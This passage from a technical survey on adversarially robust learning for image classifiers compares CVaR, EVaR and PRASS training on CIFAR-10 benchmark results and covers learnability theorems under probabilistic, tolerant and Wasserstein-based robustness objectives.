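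Gradient steps on the threshold $\alpha$ can overshoot the quantile. With $\rho = 0.01$, $M = 20$ and the listed step size of 1, the threshold falls by 1 if no sampled loss reaches it, rises by 4 if one does, and rises by 99 if all 20 do. After a jump of 99, ten steps can't bring it back to the range of ordinary losses, so the image has no influence on the model update. Smaller steps would avoid the jump but take longer to find the quantile.

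Curi, Levy and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, had already documented the same difficulty when averaging the loss over the hardest share of training examples, without adversarial perturbations. The standard method uses the same threshold formula, so most examples in a batch have a gradient of zero and the rest have one scaled up by the reciprocal of the share. On an image classification task, training on the plain average reached 85% training accuracy after nine passes through the data, while the threshold method never exceeded 70%. The threshold method usually caused numerical overflow at the same learning rate, so they had to use a much smaller one.

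They also found that it tended to produce networks whose predictions were nearly uniform across the classes. Such a network is useless but has no very large losses. With ten classes, giving each a probability of 10% results in a loss of $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ on every input. The classifier in the running example gets 98.5% of the perturbations right but has a $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.01}$ of 2.6, so by this measure the uniform network would do better on that input.

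Curi and colleagues reduced the variance by changing which examples they drew. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each training example, draws examples according to those weights, and raises an example's weight when its loss is high. It trains the network with ordinary gradient steps on the drawn examples, so no gradient needs scaling up. This reached 85% in seven passes and matched the accuracy of ordinary training with a lower CVaR. However, the method relies on seeing the same examples repeatedly, whereas random perturbations are new each time. The nearest equivalent for perturbations is to adapt the distribution they are drawn from.

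### First results on images

The table gives the first CIFAR-10 results from Robey and colleagues, in per cent, for perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel. ProbAcc($\rho$) is the share of test images that the model misclassifies under at most a fraction $\rho$ of perturbations, estimated from 100 random perturbations per image. DALE is an earlier variant of adversarial training by some of the same researchers.

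| Training | Clean | Random noise | PGD attack | ProbAcc(0.1) | ProbAcc(0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 91.31 | 1.25 | 86.35 | 79.17 |
| Random noise | 94.21 | 91.15 | 1.08 | 86.35 | 79.19 |
| Tilting | 93.19 | 89.95 | 8.93 | 84.42 | 76.46 |
| $L^q$ norm | 85.07 | 84.41 | 3.24 | 79.50 | 74.76 |
| PGD | 84.38 | 84.15 | 47.07 | 83.18 | 82.32 |
| DALE | 84.83 | 84.69 | 50.02 | 83.77 | 82.90 |
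| CVaR | 93.82 | 93.77 | 0.71 | 91.45 | 88.55 |

CVaR training lowered clean accuracy by about half a point and raised ProbAcc(0.01) by more than nine points compared with ordinary training. Its lead over the best competitor, DALE, is 5.65 points, although the paper reports more than six. The CVaR network was slightly worse than the ordinary one against PGD. The tilted network resisted the attack better, but its accuracy of 8.93% is still very poor. Tilting and the $L^q$ norm both lowered ProbAcc compared with ordinary training.

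The differences were smaller on easier data. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, CVaR training reached a ProbAcc(0.01) of 91.74%, compared with 89.92% for noise training. On MNIST, CVaR training reached 98.54%, only 0.2 points above the 98.34% for PGD training, the worst-case method. The PGD-trained MNIST network kept 94.45% accuracy under attack, while the CVaR-trained network kept 26.03%.

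I would be wary of one baseline in the CIFAR-10 table.

Noise training made no difference there, even to accuracy on noisy images, but it raised that accuracy by three points in the experiments by Wang, Webb and Rainforth. Their noise-trained network did equally well on clean and noisy images, as does the CVaR network here. Properly tuned noise training may therefore provide some of CVaR's advantage.

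Robey and colleagues found, to their surprise, that training with a larger $\rho$ tended to give better ProbAcc, and they suspected that training was unstable when $\rho$ was small. At their candidate values above 1, the threshold formula has no minimum, because lowering $\alpha$ always lowers the objective. Once $\alpha$ is below every sampled loss, all perturbations count equally and the update is the same as in noise training with a smaller learning rate. Robey and colleagues don't say which value of $\rho$ each row of the table uses. In a separate sweep, smaller values of $\rho$ raised accuracy under attack and lowered clean accuracy, which is the intended trade-off.

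Estimating ProbAcc(0.01) from 100 perturbations is also rather noisy for individual images. An image passes if at most one of the 100 perturbations fails. In the running example, 1.5% of perturbations fail, so the input should not pass, but it would pass about 56% of the time.

### EVaR, a stricter bound

The hinge in the derivation of CVaR is the lowest convex function that works. An exponential, $e^{t(\ell - u)}$, also lies above the indicator, and using it instead leads to the entropic value at risk, or EVaR:

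$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\rho = \inf_{t > 0}\; \frac{1}{t}\log\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim r}\big[e^{t\,\ell(\delta)}\big]}{\rho}$$

This is the tilted loss plus $\frac{1}{t}\log\frac{1}{\rho}$, with the best $t$ chosen automatically. In the running example at $\rho = 0.01$, the best $t$ is about 1.02 and EVaR is about 6.0. At $\rho = 0.05$ it is about 4.35. For any tolerance,

$$\rho\text{-ess sup} \;\le\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\rho \;\le\; \mathrm{EVaR}_\rho \;\le\; \text{ess sup}$$

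Both measures can also be defined using an adversary who changes the probabilities of the perturbations. As Curi and colleagues explain, CVaR is the highest average loss the adversary can cause without making any perturbation more than $1/\rho$ times as likely as before. EVaR instead limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence (also called relative entropy, hence "entropic") from the original distribution to $\log(1/\rho)$. At $\rho = 0.01$, the adversary can raise the probability of the worst perturbation in the running example from 0.1% to 10% under CVaR, and to about 75% under EVaR.

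These probabilities also weight the perturbations' gradients in training. In *PRASS*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prefer EVaR partly because it uses the whole distribution of losses, while CVaR ignores everything outside the tail. That is formally true, but in this example EVaR puts 75% of the weight on one perturbation, 23% on the 985 that the classifier already gets right, and only 2% on the other 14 failures.

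The next table compares two possible repairs, each of which brings the losses it fixes down to 0.1.

| Classifier | Failure share | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.01}$ | $\mathrm{EVaR}_{0.01}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5% | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Worst perturbation fixed | 1.4% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Other 14 failures fixed | 0.1% | 0.89 | 6.0 |

Only the second repair brings the input within the 1% tolerance. CVaR falls further for that repair, but EVaR hardly changes. EVaR suits someone for whom one extreme loss is worse than many moderate ones, but it is a poor choice for someone who wants to meet a tolerance.

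EVaR also gives a weaker bound on the failure share than CVaR. An input whose $\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho$ is below 0.693, the smallest cross-entropy loss a wrong answer can have, has a failure share of at most $\rho$. In the running example, CVaR bounds the failure share at about 5.8%, while EVaR gives only the 80% bound already obtained from the tilted loss.

### Searching for a harmful distribution

PRASS combines EVaR with a second change. Instead of a fixed perturbation distribution, it uses one that moves towards harmful perturbations during training:

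$$\min_h\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \mathrm{EVaR}_\rho\big(\ell(\delta);\, \delta \sim p\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is a family of distributions, Gaussian in the experiments. The method searches this family by adaptive stochastic search. It draws perturbations from the current distribution, scores each by a nondecreasing function $S$ of $e^{t\ell}$, and moves the distribution towards those with high scores. For the mean $\mu$ of a Gaussian, the direction of the step is

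$$\sum_k w_k\,\delta_k - \mu, \qquad w_k = \frac{S\big(e^{t\,\ell(\delta_k)}\big)}{\sum_j S\big(e^{t\,\ell(\delta_j)}\big)}$$

which is the weighted average of the sampled perturbations minus the current mean. The search needs only the losses, not their gradients with respect to the image. After several steps, the network trains on the EVaR under the resulting distribution.

If $\mathcal{P}$ contained every distribution on the perturbation set, the supremum would put all the probability on the worst perturbation, and the objective would again be worst-case risk. PRASS is milder because it restricts $\mathcal{P}$ and limits the search over it. Its tolerance $\rho$ therefore refers to a distribution that changes during training, which makes it harder to interpret than in CVaR training on uniform noise.

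Zhang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and reran CVaR training for comparison. The attack is 20-step PGD.

| Training | Clean | PGD attack | ProbAcc(0.1) | ProbAcc(0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.58 | 0.03 | 85.73 | 82.34 |
| PGD | 80.32 | 44.49 | 79.24 | 78.97 |
| CVaR, $\rho = 0.01$ | 88.47 | 1.07 | 81.18 | 78.67 |
| CVaR, $\rho = 0.1$ | 90.00 | 0.02 | 84.12 | 82.07 |
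| PRASS, $\rho = 0.01$ | 91.99 | 5.09 | 89.95 | 89.07 |
| PRASS, $\rho = 0.1$ | 92.21 | 4.27 | 90.51 | 88.52 |

PRASS clearly beats CVaR training here, but CVaR training does no better than ordinary training, which contradicts the 2022 results. This is possibly because Zhang and colleagues trained CVaR at the tolerances they wanted to achieve, while Robey and colleagues tuned $\rho$ and found that larger values worked better. Compared with ordinary training in each paper, the two methods raise ProbAcc(0.1) by about the same amount, 4.8 points for PRASS and 5.1 for CVaR as first reported.

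On CIFAR-100, the rerun of CVaR training did much better, reaching a ProbAcc(0.1) of 61.50% at $\rho = 0.1$, compared with 50.11% for ordinary training and 65.12% for PRASS. PRASS also had the best clean accuracy, 70.06% against 65.52% for ordinary training.

Small differences in these results deserve little weight. For the PRASS network trained at $\rho = 0.01$, ProbAcc(0.1) is 89.07% in one table and 89.95% in another. The share of images certified as robust at a tolerance of 0.2 is 91.33%, higher than the measured share of 90.98%, although certification should be more conservative than measurement. The compared methods also differ in both risk measure and perturbation distribution, so the results don't show how much EVaR contributed. With at most $1/\rho$ samples, EVaR might contribute nothing, because the sample versions of CVaR and EVaR then both equal the largest sampled loss.

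Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap between training and test risk. The bound depends only logarithmically on network size, but it contains a factor of $e^{ct}$, where $c$ is the largest possible loss. With $c = 8$, $t = 1$ and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, one term of the bound is about 49 at 95% confidence, six times the largest possible loss. The measured gaps are more informative. ProbAcc(0.1) was 7.5 points lower on test images than on training images for the PRASS network trained at $\rho = 0.1$, 6.6 points lower for the ordinary network and 15.2 points lower for the PGD-trained one.

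The extra emphasis on extreme losses gave very little protection against an attacker. PRASS networks kept 4% to 5% accuracy under PGD, about a tenth of what PGD training achieved. EVaR can give a rare perturbation a large weight only if the search finds it. The search moves a Gaussian towards the worst of its random samples, which explores few of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 dimensions, while PGD uses the gradient to adjust every pixel at once.

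## Relaxations that make robust learning possible from finite data

Every objective so far is an average over a data distribution, but a learner has only a finite number $N$ of examples from it. Some relaxations are useful mainly because they let researchers bound the gap between training and test risk, even if nobody trains on the relaxed objective.

In learning theory, a learner competes against a class $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers, such as all networks with a given architecture. It learns the class if, for every data distribution, the classifier $\hat h$ it returns satisfies

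$$\mathrm{Risk}(\hat h) \;\le\; \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \mathrm{Risk}(h) + \tau$$

with probability at least $1-\beta$. The number of examples may depend on $\tau$ and $\beta$ but not on the distribution. For the standard risk with two labels, such a learner exists exactly when the VC dimension of the class is finite. Empirical risk minimisation is then enough, which means returning the member of the class with the fewest errors on the training examples. This is proper learning, because the result belongs to the class. Training a neural network is also proper, since it returns a network with the chosen architecture.

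### A simple class that defeats every proper learner

Under worst-case risk, a finite VC dimension is no longer enough for proper learning. Montasser and colleagues construct a class with a VC dimension of at most 1 that no proper learner can learn from any number of examples, even if some classifier in the class has a worst-case risk of zero.

The VC dimension of a class measures how freely its members can label points. Empirical risk minimisation depends on the VC dimension of the loss class, which measures how freely those members can fail on inputs. The two dimensions are equal for the standard 0-1 loss, but the loss class can have an arbitrarily larger VC dimension under the worst-case loss.

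To see how, suppose $m$ inputs have label $+1$ and are so far apart that the balls of allowed perturbations around them don't overlap. Each string of $m$ bits gets a classifier that answers $-1$ at one chosen point in the ball around each input whose bit is 1, and $+1$ everywhere else. The points where it answers $-1$ are its errors, and no two classifiers share any of them. With three inputs, for example, classifier 101 has one error point near the first input and one near the third.

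This class can't label any two points in all four ways. If both are error points of the same classifier, every classifier gives them the same label. If they are error points of different classifiers, no classifier labels both $-1$. All the classifiers agree on any other point. But an adversary needs only one error point in a ball to make a classifier fail on that input, so classifier 101 fails on the first and third inputs and succeeds on the second. All $2^m$ patterns of failure occur, so the loss class has a VC dimension of at least $m$.

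Montasser and colleagues defeat proper learners with a class built on $3m$ inputs, containing only the classifiers that fail on exactly $m$ of them. The data distribution is uniform over some $2m$ of the inputs, and the learner sees $m$ examples. Some classifier in the class is robust on all $2m$, but the examples are all labeled $+1$ and don't show which unseen inputs can occur. Even if the learner picks a classifier that is robust on every example, that classifier still fails on $m$ unseen inputs. On average, at least half of those are among the $2m$ that can occur, so the worst-case risk is at least 1/4. Combining such classes for every $m$ produces one class that defeats proper learners at every sample size.

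The classifier that always outputs $+1$ would be perfectly robust here and could be chosen without any data, but it is outside the class, so only an improper learner may return it. Montasser and colleagues prove that every class of finite VC dimension has a successful improper learner, which trains robustly on many small subsets of the data and takes a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. Their bound on the number of examples is roughly the VC dimension times the dual VC dimension, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. The bound is about the square of the VC dimension for linear classifiers, but it is exponential in the VC dimension for some classes.

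The impossibility theorem doesn't strictly apply to digital images, because it requires infinitely many perturbations. By a lemma of Attias and colleagues, if each input has at most $K$ perturbations, the VC dimension of the loss class is at most about $\ln K$ times that of the original class. With perturbations of up to 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has at most 17 possible levels, so $\ln K$ is about 8,700. Proper learning is then possible in principle, but the bound on the data is thousands of times larger than for ordinary learning. A factor of this kind is unavoidable in general, because the construction behind the impossibility theorem also shows that proper learners sometimes need $\log K$ times as much data.

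### Two theorems about a fixed tolerance

The error points in this construction have probability zero under uniform perturbations, so tolerating rare failures removes the difficulty. In their summary of results, Robey and colleagues make the stronger claim that probabilistically robust learning needs the same amount of data as ordinary learning, but their proof covers only one specially constructed class.

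Their Proposition 4.2 replaces the error points with small regions. For a chosen threshold $\rho_o$ below 1/2, they use $\lceil\log_2(1/\rho_o)\rceil + 1$ inputs, and each region takes up at most a share $\rho_o$ of its ball, divided by the number of inputs. They then count the examples needed to estimate the lowest achievable risk to within $\tau$:

$$N = \begin{cases} \Theta\big(\log_2(1/\rho_o)/\tau^2\big) & \rho = 0 \\ \Theta\big(1/\tau^2\big) & \rho_o \le \rho \le 1-\rho_o \end{cases}$$

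Here $\Theta$ means "equal up to constant factors", and the lower line matches ordinary learning. At $\rho_o = 0.01$ there are eight inputs, so the loss class has a VC dimension of 8 when $\rho = 0$. The saving is a factor of $\log_2(1/\rho_o)$, which is only about 20 even when $\rho_o$ is one in a million, although Robey and colleagues call it exponential.

The proof also shows why learning is so easy with a tolerance. Once $\rho$ reaches $\rho_o$, every classifier in the class has the same loss on every input, so any choice is optimal. (The proof gives this loss class a VC dimension of 1, but it should be 0, because the class contains only one loss function.)

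By contrast, Raman and colleagues prove that for every $\rho \in [0, 1)$, some class with VC dimension at most 1 cannot be properly learned under the probabilistically robust loss. The perturbations are drawn uniformly from ordinary balls, so the difficulty doesn't depend on an unusual adversary.

In each ball, the construction first uses up the tolerance by marking a region with a share of exactly $\rho$ where every classifier is wrong. For each classifier whose bit for that input is 1, it then adds a small separate region where that classifier is also wrong. At $\rho = 0.01$ with extra regions of 0.1%, the classifier with bits 101 has failure shares of 1.1%, 1% and 1.1% around its three inputs, so it fails on the first and third and passes on the second. The shared regions don't raise the VC dimension, because all the classifiers agree there. The rest of the argument closely follows the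 proof for the worst case.

The table compares the three constructions, with eight inputs in each.

| Construction | Failure share where the bit is 0 | Failure share where the bit is 1 | Tolerances at which all 256 failure patterns occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single error points | 0 | 0 | none (worst case only) |
| Small regions, $\rho_o = 0.01$ | 0 | 0.125% | 0 to just under 0.125% |
| Shared region of 1% plus extra regions of 0.1% | 1% | 1.1% | 1% to just under 1.1% |

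Proposition 4.2 and the theorem of Raman and colleagues are compatible because each shows only that some class with the stated property exists. The proposition uses a class whose failures all fit within the tolerance, while the theorem uses one whose failure shares fall both above and below it. Neither result establishes how much data a typical network needs. But the theorem does show that probabilistically robust learning sometimes needs more data than ordinary learning, at least for proper learners.

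### Losses without a jump

The hard class depends on the loss treating failure shares of 1% and 1.1% as opposites. Raman and colleagues show that the problem disappears if the loss changes gradually. With labels $+1$ and $-1$, they define the robust margin of a classifier at an input as

$$y\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim r}\big[h(x+\delta)\big] = 1 - 2\varphi_h(x,y)$$

where $\varphi_h$ is the failure share. The margin is 1 if no perturbations fail and $-1$ if all of them do. A loss is $L$-Lipschitz in the margin if changing the margin by some amount changes the loss by at most $L$ times that amount. For any such loss, empirical risk minimisation learns every class of finite VC dimension from

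$$N = O\left(\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})\,L^2\ln(L/\tau) + \ln(1/\beta)}{\tau^2}\right)$$

examples, whatever the perturbation set and distribution.

The proof uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels. Applying one fixed perturbation to every training input gives another ordinary sample, so the VC dimension bounds the complexity on that sample. Averaging over perturbations can't increase this bound, because choosing the best classifier separately for each perturbation fits at least as well as using one classifier for all of them. Passing the margin through the loss then multiplies the complexity by at most $L$.

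Under the 0-1 loss, most of the objectives discussed so far depend only on the failure share, so their constants are easy to work out.

| Objective | Loss at failure share $\varphi$ | $L$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average | $\varphi$ | 0.5 |
| Tilted, $t = 5$ | $\frac{1}{5}\ln\big(1 + \varphi(e^5 - 1)\big)$ | about 15 |
| CVaR, $\rho = 0.01$ | $\min\{\varphi/0.01,\, 1\}$ | 50 |
| $L^2$ norm | $\sqrt{\varphi}$ | none (infinitely steep at 0) |
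| Fixed tolerance | 1 if $\varphi > \rho$, otherwise 0 | none (jump at $\rho$) |

The $L^2$ norm is a milder exception than the fixed tolerance because it is continuous and a Lipschitz loss can approximate it as closely as needed. The theorem also doesn't cover training on the cross-entropy loss, which depends on more than whether each answer is right.

A gradual loss can still require a lot of data if it is steep. For example, a ramp that is 0 up to a failure share of 0.01 and rises to 1 at 0.02 has a slope of 100 in the failure share. The margin changes twice as fast as the failure share, so $L = 50$. Because the main term of the bound contains $L^2$, the bound gives a sample size 2,500 times as large as for a loss with $L = 1$, and somewhat larger with the logarithm. This is only an upper bound, so the learner may need much less data.

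Learnability also does not guarantee a good classifier. Raman and colleagues give an example with one-dimensional inputs, where the classifiers are $\mathrm{sign}(\sin(\omega x))$ for every real $\omega$ and a perturbation multiplies the input by a random number between $-1$ and $1$. This class has infinite VC dimension, but it is learnable because positive and negative multipliers cancel, giving every classifier with $\omega \ne 0$ the same 50% failure share at every nonzero input.

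### Sandwich uniform convergence

Gradual losses also help when the learner trains on a loss that jumps. Suppose three losses between 0 and 1 satisfy $\ell_1 \le \tilde\ell \le \ell_2$ for every classifier and input. Suppose also that $\tilde\ell$ has uniform convergence, meaning that with enough data its training average is close to its true average for all classifiers in the class at once. Raman and colleagues show that minimising $\ell_2$ on the training data then gives a guarantee about $\ell_1$.

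Let $\hat h$ be the classifier the learner returns and $h^\star$ the one with the lowest true risk under $\ell_2$. Writing $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ for the training average,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_1(\hat h)] \le \mathbb{E}[\tilde\ell(\hat h)] \le \hat{\mathbb{E}}[\tilde\ell(\hat h)] + \tfrac{\tau}{2} \le \hat{\mathbb{E}}[\ell_2(\hat h)] + \tfrac{\tau}{2} \le \hat{\mathbb{E}}[\ell_2(h^\star)] + \tfrac{\tau}{2} \le \mathbb{E}[\ell_2(h^\star)] + \tau$$

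Uniform convergence is needed only for the middle loss. The last step doesn't need it because it concerns a single fixed classifier, for which the average training loss is reliable. The middle loss only has to exist, and the learner never computes it. Raman and colleagues call this "sandwich uniform convergence".

The ramp from 0.01 to 0.02 lies between the step losses at those two tolerances. So the classifier with the fewest training failures at a tolerance of 1% has a true risk at 2% that is at most $\tau$ above the best achievable risk at 1%. This bound holds for every class of finite VC dimension, including those that are impossible to learn properly at 1% alone. In the table's last example, the extra regions of 0.1% no longer matter when the final test uses a tolerance of 2%.

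A ramp from 0 to $\rho$ gives a result about ordinary adversarial training. It lies between the step loss at $\rho$ and the worst-case 0-1 loss, so a learner that minimises worst-case training error satisfies

$$\mathrm{PR}(\hat h;\rho) \;\le\; \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \mathrm{AR}(h) + \tau \qquad \text{if } N \ge O\left(\frac{\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})}{\rho^2}\ln\frac{1}{\rho\tau} + \ln\frac{1}{\beta}}{\tau^2}\right)$$

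Adversarial training may leave many new inputs vulnerable to an attack, but with enough data, only a small share of perturbations will cause errors on most of those inputs. In the example with single error points, random perturbations never hit the remaining errors. The guarantee holds for any perturbation distribution fixed in advance, and the learner doesn't need to know the distribution.

The result is encouraging but far from practical. Even with a VC dimension of 1, $\rho = 0.01$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the factor $1/(\rho^2\tau^2)$ alone is a million, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The theorem also assumes that the learner achieves the lowest possible worst-case training error, which PGD training doesn't guarantee.

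### Competing with a classifier that resists larger perturbations

A fixed tolerance permits some failures within the perturbation set. Tolerant learning, despite its name, doesn't. The learner must still resist every perturbation of size up to $\epsilon$, but its competitor has to resist larger ones:

$$\mathrm{AR}_{\epsilon}(\hat h) \;\le\; \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \mathrm{AR}_{(1+\gamma)\epsilon}(h) + \tau$$

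With $\epsilon = 8/255$ and $\gamma = 0.25$, we test the learned classifier at 8/255 but compare it with the best classifier at 10/255, a limit 25% larger. The argument for the relaxation is that users rarely have a strong reason to prefer exactly 8/255 to a slightly different limit.

This relaxation weakens the benchmark. If two inputs with different labels are 18/255 apart, a classifier can be robust on both at 8/255 but not at 10/255, where their perturbation sets overlap. This overlap shouldn't be a problem for CIFAR-10, since Yang and colleagues found that the closest training images from different classes are about 54/255 apart. But the best network of a given architecture could still do noticeably worse at the larger perturbation size.

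Enlarging the competitor's perturbation set doesn't by itself make proper learning possible. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, prove that for any upper limit on $\gamma$, there is a class with VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can robustly learn at any $\gamma$ up to that limit. This is plausible because if the inputs are far enough apart that the larger balls don't overlap, and the error points are inside the smaller balls, a classifier fails on the same inputs at both sizes.

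The same three researchers had introduced tolerant learning in 2022. Ashtiani and colleagues say their earlier learner needed a number of examples linear in the VC dimension but used a complicated compression method. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that ordinary robust training on the larger set was enough, but only for classes that satisfy a regularity condition. Raman and colleagues prove a similar result for classifiers that, whenever they make an error, repeat the same error throughout a small ball of perturbations. This condition holds for linear classifiers but rules out classifiers with isolated error points.

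The 2025 method needs no such condition, because it removes isolated errors after training. It has two steps:

1. Find the classifier in the class with the lowest worst-case training error for perturbations of size up to $(1+\gamma)\epsilon$.
2. To classify a new point, take a majority vote of that classifier's answers over the ball of radius $\gamma\epsilon$ around the point.

In the disjoint-ball example, the vote removes every error point and leaves the classifier that always outputs $+1$. The final classifier is generally not in the original class, but Ashtiani and colleagues call the method "almost proper" because it only smooths a classifier from that class.

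A majority vote can also turn right answers into wrong ones, as in the objection to Zhang and Sun's argument. Training against a larger set of perturbations prevents that here. If a perturbation moves an input by at most $\epsilon$, the whole voting ball around the new point lies within $(1+\gamma)\epsilon$ of the original input. If a classifier is right everywhere within that larger distance, the majority vote is therefore right at every such perturbed input.

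The same geometry leads to the bound on the number of examples. If the vote goes wrong, the trained classifier must be wrong on at least half of some voting ball, which is a definite share of the larger ball. By standard VC theory, a finite set of test perturbations can detect every error region that large. The worst-case loss over this finite set lies between the two losses of interest, so the argument is again a sandwich. If some classifier in the class has zero risk on the larger set, the method succeeds with

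$$N = \tilde{O}\left(\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})\big(\log \mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + d\log(1+1/\gamma)\big) + \log(1/\beta)}{\tau}\right)$$

examples, where $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and some logarithmic factors. The finite set appears only in the proof.

The term $d\log(1+1/\gamma)$ grows slowly as $\gamma$ shrinks. For CIFAR-10, where $d = 3{,}072$, it is about 4,900 at $\gamma = 0.25$ and 6,800 at $\gamma = 0.125$. It depends more strongly on the dimension $d$, which doesn't appear in the bounds for Lipschitz losses.

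The finite-set argument can also improve the guarantee for adversarial training. If a predictor fails on more than a share $\rho$ of perturbations, a well-chosen set of about $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})/\rho$ perturbations is certain to include one of the failures. The worst-case loss over that set can replace the ramp in the sandwich, which changes the factor $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})/\rho^2$ to roughly $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})\log(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})/\rho)$. With a VC dimension of 1 and $\rho = 0.01$, that is about 5 instead of 10,000, before constants. Much of the original factor's growth as $\rho$ shrinks therefore comes from the method of proof.

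When no classifier in the class is perfectly robust, Ashtiani and colleagues use a grid fine enough that every point is within $\gamma\epsilon$ of a grid point. The learner trains against the grid points in each larger ball, then gives each new point the label of its nearest grid point. The number of examples needed is again linear in the VC dimension, with $d(\log(1+1/\gamma) + \log d)$ as the other main factor and $\tau^2$ in the denominator.

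These bounds apply to the number of training examples, not the amount of computation. Both learners are assumed to have a procedure that exactly minimizes robust training error, and for a CIFAR-10 image at $\gamma = 0.25$, the bound on the number of grid points per ball exceeds $10^{6000}$.

Unlabelled data can reduce the number of labels a tolerant learner needs. If some classifier is perfectly robust on the larger set, the learner can try every labelling of the unlabelled inputs and keep one classifier for each labelling that the class can fit robustly. It then uses the labelled examples only to choose among these classifiers. The number of labels needed depends mainly on how many whole balls the class can label in every possible way, which is never more than the VC dimension and can be much less. Without a perfectly robust classifier, the guarantee weakens to about three times the best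 achievable risk. The method is infeasible as written, since even 100 unlabelled inputs have $2^{100}$ possible labellings.

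## Charging the adversary for distance instead of capping it

Charging the adversary for distance removes the cliff at 8/255 and, in its basic form, needs no perturbation distribution.

The idea comes from distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which operations researchers developed for decisions under an uncertain probability distribution. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. A DRO learner minimises the expected loss under the worst distribution in some set $\mathcal{P}$:

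$$\min_h \; \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\big[\ell(h, z)\big]$$

Here $z$ stands for an input with its label. The adversary now changes the whole data distribution instead of one input at a time.

### The cost of moving probability mass

For adversarial examples, $\mathcal{P}$ usually contains the distributions within some Wasserstein distance of the data distribution $P_0$. Turning $P_0$ into $P$ means moving probability mass between inputs, and a transport plan $M$ specifies how much goes from each point to each other point. If moving one unit of mass from $z_0$ to $z$ costs $c(z, z_0)$, the cheapest plan costs

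$$W_c(P, P_0) = \inf_{M}\; \mathbb{E}_{(z, z_0) \sim M}\big[c(z, z_0)\big]$$

Changing a label has infinite cost, so the adversary changes only the image. Kullback–Leibler divergence wouldn't work here because it is infinite whenever $P$ gives positive probability to images that have probability zero under $P_0$.

When $c$ is squared distance, the Wasserstein distance of order 2 is the square root of this cost. The infinity-Wasserstein distance is the largest distance that any mass moves, under the transport plan that minimizes that largest distance. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$, the adversary does best by moving every input to its own worst perturbation, so the DRO objective equals worst-case robust risk. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves this for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values, and *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport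 and Optimal Couplings* (2019) also states the equivalence.

A limit on average movement gives the adversary more freedom than a hard cap on each input. Suppose four equally common inputs, all classified correctly, are 2, 6, 10 and 14 units from the decision boundary. With a hard cap of 8, the adversary can push the first two across, so the worst-case risk is 50%. With an order-2 Wasserstein radius of 8, the average squared distance can be at most 64, or 256 in total for the four inputs. Pushing the first three across uses $4 + 36 + 100 = 140$. The remaining 116 is enough to move 59% of the mass at the fourth input across, which raises the error rate to 90%.

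At equal radius, this objective is stricter than worst-case robust risk. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) also gives a formula for small radii. A hard cap raises the average loss by about the radius times the mean slope of the loss over the data, while an order-2 budget raises it by about the radius times the root mean square slope. For two inputs with slopes 1 and 3, the increases are about 2 and 2.24 times the radius. The adversary gets the larger increase under the order-2 budget by moving the steeper input three times as far as the other.

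### A price instead of a budget

The relaxation comes from fixing a price instead of a budget. A shared budget ties all the inputs together, because whatever the adversary spends on one is unavailable for the others. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, gave up on prescribing a budget and charged a price $\gamma$ per unit of transport cost. The problem then splits into a separate one for each input:

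$$\sup_P \big\{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] - \gamma W_c(P, P_0)\big\} = \mathbb{E}_{z_0 \sim P_0}\big[\phi_\gamma(z_0)\big], \qquad \phi_\gamma(z_0) = \sup_z \big\{\ell(z) - \gamma\, c(z, z_0)\big\}$$

In the running example, suppose that reaching the perturbation with loss 8 costs 4, and reaching the nearest one with loss 2 costs 0.5. Staying put costs nothing and has a loss of 0.1. At $\gamma = 1$, the adversary chooses the loss of 8, for a net gain of 4. At $\gamma = 2$, that choice would net 0, so the adversary chooses the loss of 2, for a net gain of 1. Above $\gamma = 3.8$, the adversary does best by staying put. The number of perturbations that fail doesn't affect these results.

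If the loss is linear with slope $a$ and the penalty is $\gamma$ times squared distance, the adversary maximises $a\delta - \gamma\delta^2$. The best move is $\delta = a/(2\gamma)$, which raises the loss by $a^2/(2\gamma)$. The penalty subtracts half of that, so the objective rises by $a^2/(4\gamma)$. Under a hard cap of $\epsilon$ on distance, it rises by $a\epsilon$.

| Slope | Distance moved at $\gamma = 2$ | Added at $\gamma = 2$ | Added with a cap of 0.5 |
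|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 1.5 |

Tripling the slope of the loss triples the increase in loss under a cap but multiplies it by nine under a penalty. Training with a penalty therefore gives more weight to the inputs where the loss is steepest than training with a cap does.

### How a high price removes the false peaks

A high enough price leaves the inner maximisation with only one peak, provided that the loss is smooth. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The loss then curves upwards at a rate of at most $L$, while $\gamma\|z - z_0\|^2$ curves at the rate $2\gamma$. If $2\gamma > L$, the difference between them curves downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least

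$$\kappa = 2\gamma - L$$

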